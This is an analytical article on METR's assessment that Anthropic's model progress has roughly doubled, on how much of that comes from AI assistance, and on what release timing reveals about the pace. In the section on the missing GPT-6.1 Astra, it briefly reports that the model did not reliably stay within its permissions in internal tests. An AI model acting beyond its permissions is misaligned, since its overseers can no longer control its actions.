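METR's team worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use inside the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis.

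According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and worked from Anthropic's records of their scores. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose when a finding depended on removed material. Among other things, it could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.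 Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment in interpreting the evidence, as well as its honesty.

One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized the redactions. But thezvi points out that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

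### How the scores lead to 1.9

In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart and put the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and the estimate then ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

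The assumption determines how much ability a gain in score represents. Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 60% in one year, and from 90% to 95% in a later year. On the logistic curve, the later gain in ability is 1.8 times the earlier one. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it is 1.4 times the earlier one. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so many of its recent gains lie near the top of the scale, where the choice of curve matters most.

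When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Earlier Claude models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the real speed-up is below 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

METR's overall judgment is that the pace has about doubled, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, a wider range than the statistical interval. This judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team shared it. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually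 slow. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

Whether the true figure is just above or just below two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the threshold as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the change plausibly come from AI rather than computing power or other inputs.

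In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had already passed that mark. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, so the public and private descriptions can refer to nearly the same number.

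KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

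### A jump, a faster pace, or both

Several accounts of what happened fit the same scores. The table compares them using round numbers, with an old pace of 15 points a year and, for accounts that include a jump, a rise of 6 points at Mythos in April 2026. The last three columns show Anthropic's total gain in points since October 2025.

| Account | Main cause | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
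|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at Mythos, then the old pace | A larger model | 13.5 | 21 | 28.5 |
| Jump at Mythos, then 1.6 times the old pace (dprkay) | A larger model, then AI assistance | 13.5 | 25.5 | 37.5 |
| One lasting change to 1.9 times the old pace (nostalgebraist) | Large-scale reinforcement learning | 14 | 28.5 | 43 |
| Lasting change to 1.9 times the old pace (METR) | Mixed at first, now mostly AI assistance | 14 | 28.5 | 43 or more |

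For April 2026, all four accounts predicted almost the same score. By October, a jump followed by a return to the old pace would put the score 7.5 points below METR's line. That gap should be visible if the AECI's errors are similar to the public index's, which are roughly 3 points either way. But only a few models date from those last months, and the most recent are unreleased.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three Anthropic models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that these models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to METR's 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that Anthropic returned to its old pace after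 Mythos.

METR's chart dates both unreleased and older models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees. If it had used the later public launch dates for the older models, the newest ones would have seemed to follow them too soon, and the slope would have been too steep.

The new points are also less independent than they look. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, so dprkay suspects that each pair shares a pre-trained model (the network before the final stages of training). The unreleased versions score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than their public counterparts, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If dprkay is right, these two points confirm the level of models outsiders already knew about, and much of the new information comes from the later models.

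Even with all the points included, the data do not rule out a jump. dprkay had a Claude model redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by 1.63 times the old slope also fits well. If the faster slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from Mythos, the multiple rises to 1.69. In the table, a jump followed by a moderately faster pace is only 3 points below METR's line in October 2026, which is within the likely error. By April 2027 the gap would be 5 or 6 points.

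The usual explanation for the jump is that Mythos was an unusually large model, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay suggests that both can be true if Mythos was on Anthropic's long-run trend for training compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

The choice of models can also make the recent slope too steep. A line through the Opus models alone rises 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points that dprkay gets for the Mythos family. These two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. The Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on output from Mythos. That would help customers who use Opus, but it wouldn't make the most capable models any better.

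### One speed-up per company?

The blogger nostalgebraist challenged METR's explanation but not its slope. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist split the public index by company and found that the field's 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled with reasoning models, and because its models set most of the records for a while, its trend became the field's. Anthropic's pace did not speed up in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even without the AECI or the unreleased models.

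On this reading, each company sped up once, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice and ending up four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's speed-up needs a new cause, since large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning might have taken effect there a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because coding agents in 2024 were not good enough.

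An apparent acceleration in a total can disappear when the total is split by company. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualized 8-fold rate in early 2026. Over the same years, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, came to make up a larger share of the total.

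A similar shift helps reconcile METR's result with the steady pace of the public frontier. In Epoch AI's September figures, the frontier rises no faster from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 than in the year before GPT-5. Anthropic could have doubled its pace over those months without changing the frontier's slope, as long as much of its gain went into catching up with the leading models. Now that its models are at the frontier, the public trend should start to steepen if Anthropic keeps gaining 29 points a year.

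Public scores also allow a rough check of nostalgebraist's timing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI, and Opus 4.6, released some 20 months later, scores 155, a gain of about 15 points a year. Even if the rate was 29 points a year over the last four months, it was about 12 over the first 16, assuming that points on the two indexes are worth about the same. The whole frontier had gained only about 8 points a year before its bend in April 2024. Anthropic may therefore have been moving faster than the old frontier well before late 2025, in which case a delayed version of OpenAI's speed-up would account for less of its progress. But this check is inconclusive because it depends on a single pair of scores.

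METR's finding about compute does not refute nostalgebraist either, because a company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the old rate. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used in each area, but readers cannot see those figures. If they showed a sharp rise in compute for reinforcement learning shortly before October 2025, they would support nostalgebraist's explanation.

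OpenAI's next models offer another test, because OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. dprkay cites OpenAI data in which the researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. If AI assistance can double a company's pace, OpenAI should speed up a second time. If OpenAI stays at the pace it reached in 2024, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes more likely.

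### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take one or two days, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports the company's claim that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%. None of that work was fully autonomous. METR also heard that AI mainly assists researchers, though staff described "signs of life" in more independent work on model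 training.

Other causes remain possible. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, except to say that it was a "non-AI factor". Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. The acceleration of 2024 weakens this argument, because it has lasted about two years and AI assistance cannot have caused it at the start. A new training method can keep producing gains for a long time as a company puts more computation into it.

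The timing suggests that AI assistance explains only part of the acceleration. A researcher who gets a better coding agent must still design experiments, run them and train a new model before any score improves. dprkay guesses that this delay is three to six months longer for pre-training than for later stages of training. Opus 4.5, the first agent many programmers trusted with whole jobs, came out in late November 2025, after the acceleration had begun. METR accepts that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and thinks AI assistance has accounted for a larger share since then.

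If so, the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew, because the pace stayed near 1.9 times the old one throughout. That is possible, but it would be a convenient coincidence. dprkay prefers an account that avoids it, in which Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The errors on each score are so large that such a gradual rise would be hard to tell from a single bend.

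### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have multiplied the output of the company's researchers by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra estimates a factor of about ten. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Researchers improve only part of what makes models better. Overall progress also comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up. If better algorithms supplied a share s of earlier progress, and AI makes algorithmic progress m times as fast, then

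overall pace = (1 − s) + s × m.

If algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, algorithmic progress must become 3 times as fast (m = 3) for the overall pace to double. If they supplied two thirds, m must be 2.5. Cotra also gives 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

Better algorithms require computing power as well as labour, because researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives the two inputs equal weight. If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

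The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each further one takes more work. At the old pace, hiring and growing compute made up for this. To sustain the new pace for months, AI has to contribute more and more, which brings Cotra's estimate to a factor of about ten. She compares it to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, since large teams lose time to coordination.

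The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table leaves out the allowance for harder ideas and covers the range of speed-ups that would not have surprised METR. It assumes that algorithms supplied half of earlier progress and that AI caused all of the speed-up.

| Overall pace | Labour needed if its weight is 0.7 | Weight 0.5 (Cotra) | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | 2.0 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 times |
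| 2 times | 4.8 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 3 times | 10 times | 25 times | 214 times |

A low weight for labour means researchers mostly wait for computing power, so even an enormous gain in their speed helps little. Some values in the last column are hard to believe, so if experiments are the main constraint, AI assistance alone is unlikely to have doubled the pace.

Cotra notes that her figure agrees with informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. On average, respondents estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, so the agreement adds little support for her figure.

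Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that, under standard economic models, this increase implies coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if output doubled, the overall pace of progress could be only 1.3 times what it was before.

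The best reason to doubt the tenfold figure is how quickly the gain would have had to grow. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses the fourfold gain claimed with Mythos Preview. It takes this to mean that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. The post considered so large a gain very unlikely. In Cotra's formula, fourfold labour makes algorithms improve twice as fast and raises the overall pace to 1.5 to 1.7 times the old one. A rise from less than fourfold to tenfold within months would be extraordinary. Either the earlier estimate was too low, or AI assistance improved very fast over the summer, or the speed-up owes more to other causes than Cotra assumes.

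### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding would mean that each model speeds up research on the next one, which then helps even more. This happens only if AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder.

Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation requires twice as much research as the one before. If each generation makes researchers 2.5 times as productive as they were with the previous one, the next takes 4.8 months and the one after that takes 3.8. If it makes them only 1.5 times as productive, the next two take 8 and 10.7 months. AI helps more with every generation in both cases, but in the second it doesn't help enough to offset the extra research, so progress slows unless staff or computing power also grows.

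METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Scores have risen faster since October 2025, but there is no clear sign that the pace keeps increasing. Results from two or three more generations of models would test this better than any calculation from this year's scores.

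Naam doubts that such scores point to imminent superintelligence, because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. He cites internal data from Google and OpenAI, and finds that the gap between benchmark trends and real work is widening.

If he is right about the messy work, that work limits the feedback. A researcher who spends 20% of the day on things that AI can't speed up can become at most five times as productive, even if AI does everything else instantly. To become ten times as productive, the researcher could spend no more than 10% of the day on them. Choosing the next experiment or interpreting an ambiguous result could easily take longer than that.

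Naam's evidence does not directly contradict METR's, because Naam and METR studied different companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published any in comparable detail. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on November 5 that the company would release its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. He also defended the redactions, arguing that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. It is therefore doubtful that the analysis will include the figures on reinforcement learning and real research tasks that would do most to settle the dispute.

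## What do model releases reveal about the pace?

Outsiders can count a company's model releases but rarely see its internal scores. In September 2026, an animated chart on X put the average interval between major models from OpenAI and Anthropic at 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. An article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), reports that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted a new model every day by early 2027.

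The chart's own numbers imply a much later date. The interval between releases shrank fourfold in three years, so it halved about every 18 months. At that rate, it would take another six years to fall from 18 days to one. The interval also depends on which companies are counted. Ten Chinese companies released at least 28 flagships over the same months of 2026, and including them lowers the average to about six days, although no company has sped up.

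In the magazine Fast Company, Sullivan (2026) compared the average interval between flagship releases in the first half of 2026 with that in the second half up to late September. Anthropic's fell from 46 days to 26, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. The interval between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company. Many of the other releases repackaged an earlier flagship, often at a different price.

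These averages come from very few releases. Only twelve weeks of the second half of the year had passed, so Anthropic's 26-day average is based on three or four models, and one fewer would have raised it to 35 to 39 days. Anthropic's Opus releases did not speed up over the summer. Opus 4.8 came 42 days after Opus 4.7, Opus 5 came 57 days after that, and Opus 5.5 followed 60 days later.

A steady interval between releases doesn't prove a steady pace of progress, because the pace is the number of releases in a given period multiplied by the average gain from each. If METR is right that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, and new flagships came no more often than before, each one must have been a larger improvement on average.

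### Why each step looks small

The frontier gains about 15 points a year on the ECI. At that pace, the more often companies release models, the less each one adds.

| Releases a year | Average gain per release | Releases needed for a gain of more than 4.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 points | 1 |
| 6 | 2.5 points | 2 |
| 12 | 1.25 points | 4 |

The last column allows for measurement error. A single model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, and if the errors of two models are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 4.2 points. With twelve releases a year, neighbouring models are therefore impossible to tell apart. But in every row a clear difference takes four months to appear, so it makes sense to compare models released at least four months apart and ignore those in between.

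In practice the errors are not fully independent, because many models take the same tests. Epoch AI has since changed its method to allow direct comparisons between models, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

Real releases look much like the middle row. In Epoch AI's data of September 1, models set twelve new records between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The average step was 2.2 points, and only two steps were larger than 3. The twelve steps add up to 26 points, more than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5, which disappointed much of the public, was only 2.5 points above a model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

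### Why frequent releases can look like acceleration

The opposite mistake is to see faster progress when companies are only releasing models more often. In this invented example, a company's ability rises by a steady 15 points a year. It releases one model at the start of year one and another at the start of year two, then switches to monthly releases. An analyst records the best available score each day and averages the scores by year.

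| Year | Releases | Average best score | Gain | Average with daily interpolation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | | 107.5 | |
| 2 | 1 | 115 | 15 | 122.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 136.9 | 21.9 | 137.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | 151.9 | 15 | 152.5 | 15 |

With yearly releases, the public model is on average 7.5 points behind what the company can do. Monthly releases cut that lag to 0.6 points. In year three, the public frontier gains the 6.9-point difference once, on top of the usual 15 points, so progress seems to be 46% faster.

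The last two columns use daily interpolation, the series in Epoch AI's analysis that rises evenly from one record to the next, and the false acceleration disappears. But this method gives no values for the days after the latest record, since there is no later point to draw a line to. It also spreads a real overnight jump across the weeks or months before it.

### How long a leader lasts

GPT-4 held the top score on the ECI for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports these figures from Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasts about seven weeks.

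A model loses the lead as soon as another scores higher by any margin, so shorter leads don't mean that progress is now seven times as fast. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the error in either score. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is worth about 2 points, so frequent releases will produce short leads even if the rate of progress never changes.

Frequent changes in the leading model don't always mean close competition between companies. In Epoch AI's September data, four OpenAI models in a row held the lead from December 11, 2025 to June 9, 2026, for an average of 45 days each, so the company led for six months.

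### What sets the date and the name

新智元 attributes the shorter intervals to AI's growing role in building its successors. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, was more doubtful. He told Sullivan he thought any speed-up came from a better understanding of what customers want and from pressure by developers of open models. Release dates can't settle this disagreement because many other things affect them.

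One signal of the pace is price. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* says they perform similarly to the companies' previous releases at lower cost. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $5 in July, according to Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* (2026).

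Such releases still show how quickly an ability gets cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 156.2 on the ECI, the same as the best model of February 2026, five months earlier. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that near-frontier performance had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on the firm's index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

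Competition also affects when companies release models. Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran told Sullivan that AI companies time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day in both February and September, and four Chinese companies released flagship models in the week before the Lunar New Year. The timing of research results alone is unlikely to explain these clusters.

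Customers switch to new models quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports usage data from Vercel, a company that routes software developers' requests to AI models. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch, and Vercel puts a model's half-life at about six weeks. Vercel's customers can switch models very easily, so other users may be slower. Still, a company with an ageing model has a strong commercial reason to release a new one, even if the improvement is small.

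Plans to sell shares add to the pressure. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's finance chief had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. Newcomer's *The AI 100* expected Anthropic's share offering in November. Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook told Sullivan that before listing, both companies have to show that their spending can produce success repeatedly, not just once. Regular releases help them show this.

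Governments can delay or interrupt a release. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June after a US government order and restored it on July 1. The newsletter codingwithroby reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, while everyone else waited about twelve days during a White House review. At 14 points a year, a twelve-day delay amounts to less than half a point, which hardly affects a trend line. But twelve days is nearly a quarter of OpenAI's 51-day release interval, so delays can easily distort a count of intervals.

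Version numbers are no better as a guide. These are the gains between some successive models in Epoch AI's September data.

| Step | Time between releases | Gain on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 23.8 points |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 3 months | −0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 10 weeks | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10 weeks | 1.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 8 weeks | 3.9 points |

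The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was larger than the step to Opus 5, though the difference between the two steps is within the margin of error. A higher version number doesn't guarantee a better model. GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, scored 13 points below the older GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began using the number for the generation and a name such as Sol or Luna for the model's job, so comparisons between generations are meaningful only for models with the same name.

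Sullivan's distinction between new and repackaged flagships has a similar weakness. He gives Opus 5.5 as an example of repackaging, but a month later it shared first place on the ECI.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "a new generation of intelligence". The company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* reported that some of the same people greeted both models as historic.

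GPT-6 Astra's score on the ECI was on trend. The best public model in April, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7. Astra came out 133 days later, and at 14 points a year the frontier should have gained 5.1 points in that time, reaching about 167. Epoch AI gave Astra 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 167 on another page. Epoch AI's fitted trend line, which uses records only up to June, predicts 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8.

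If the frontier's pace had doubled in April, the same calculation would have given a forecast of 172, above the interval. A smaller speed-up is harder to rule out. At 1.4 times the old pace, METR's estimate when it includes all developers, the forecast would have been 169, and a score of 166 could fall 3 points below that by chance.

The estimated pace depends heavily on which earlier model Astra is compared with. In Lee's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, so Astra gained 4 points in eight weeks, a rate of 26 points a year. Measured from GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's best earlier model, the gain was slightly over 4 points in 19 weeks, or about 12 points a year. The first rate is almost twice the trend, while the second is a little below it. The second comparison is fairer because it measures OpenAI's best model against its previous best.

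Astra also did not lead on every measure. Lee gives it a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra level with Fable 5.1 on its index in September, though Astra used about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI reported a similar gain in efficiency on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A customer may care more about the time saved than about the 7 extra percentage points.

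The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions and requires it to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve nearly all the games. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a "provider adapter". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the standard harness discards the model's internal reasoning after each move so that models from different companies face the same conditions, while the adapter lets Astra keep it.

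Only the 62.7% is suitable for measuring progress over time. ARC Prize had measured 0.5% for the best model in March and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Converting the three scores to ability with the inverse of the logistic curve gives a rise of 4.5 units in the four months to July and 1.4 units in the next six weeks, or about one unit a month in both periods. The first rate is only approximate because the March score is so close to zero. Greg Kamradt, the organisation's president, called Astra "a meaningful step change", and the last rise looks enormous in percentage points, but the converted scores show very fast progress on this benchmark with no sign that it sped up with Astra.

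The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do when it can keep its earlier reasoning, which may well be closer to how customers use the model. Comparing it with Opus 5's 30.2% would credit Astra with an improvement that comes partly from the harness, and other models might also score higher if they could keep their reasoning. Neither figure establishes that Astra is an AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize makes the same point, because its games are closed and follow fixed rules.

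### The missing GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready to follow within weeks but abandoned its release over safety concerns. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned the release for October and that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

Seven weeks after Astra's launch, the public frontier had barely moved. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of the ECI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1 at 166. The trend adds only about 2 points in seven weeks, too little to distinguish from error, so a chart of releases could look like a plateau even if progress had continued at its usual pace. OpenAI had evidently kept developing its models, as Anthropic had with the unreleased ones METR examined.

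OpenAI has not published an ECI score for the missing model, so it doesn't prove that progress continued at the old pace, but it does affect how to read the next release. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored 168 in October and its successor scores 171 in January 2027. The public would see a single step of 5 points from the earlier Astra's 166, more than twice the average step, and might take it for a jump. Over the four months since that earlier release, 5 points is a rate of 15 points a year.

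## What causes a change of pace?

AI companies can improve a model by training it with more computing power, better methods or better data, or by letting it compute for longer each time somebody uses it. If these improvements all continue at steady rates, capability should rise at a steady pace too. A lasting change of pace therefore requires at least one of them to speed up or slow down.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, and dataset size 2.5-fold. These rates overlap, because training on more data takes more compute. Researchers therefore often combine two factors, training compute and software efficiency (including better data), into a single measure called effective compute. If a company uses 5 times as much training compute as last year and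 its software is 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 15 times as large, meaning that it would have needed 15 times last year's training compute to build the same model with last year's software.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) split the yearly growth in compute into cheaper hardware (1.5-fold) and higher spending (2.5-fold). Multiplying these by a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

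Suppose an index gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the index rises 11.8 points a year. Doubling that pace would require 225-fold growth a year, because each equal gain in points requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. If training compute still grew fivefold a year, software would have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold. A single invention that makes training ten times as efficient adds 10 points, or about ten months of progress, after which the index rises at its old pace.

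An unusually large training run, like the one that may have produced Claude Mythos Preview, also causes a jump in capabilities. Todd notes that such a run makes future capabilities arrive sooner, but that a company can't keep enlarging its runs at the same rate.

Effective compute leaves out inference compute, which can partly replace training compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites estimates that multiplying inference compute by 1,000 helps about as much as multiplying training compute by 100.

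### How fast does software improve?

Nobody can observe software efficiency directly. One way to estimate it is to compare the training compute of two equally capable models. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter shows how badly this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 5<sup>12</sup>-fold, or about 244 million-fold. The other method fits a statistical model to many systems, but one influential version falsely assumes that every company has equally good software at any given time.

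Estimates therefore vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a published range of 3 to 60 times a year. When Ho and colleagues compared individual models directly, they got results from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, and called the method quite unreliable. The Epoch AI essay also gives a guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. The table shows what this range implies if training compute grows fivefold a year. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

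| Yearly gain from software | Growth in effective compute | Share due to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 70% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% |

The estimates don't show whether most progress comes from computing power or from better software. The answer matters for forecasts of self-sustaining progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used simulations to test whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. It did in 49% of all simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

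Some of the measured efficiency also comes from how researchers count compute. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the teacher's training compute. But estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, which is different from making the most capable models better.

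### A few large ideas or many small ones?

Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the question experimentally and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution. On a small transformer, they replaced components with older versions, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers), and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

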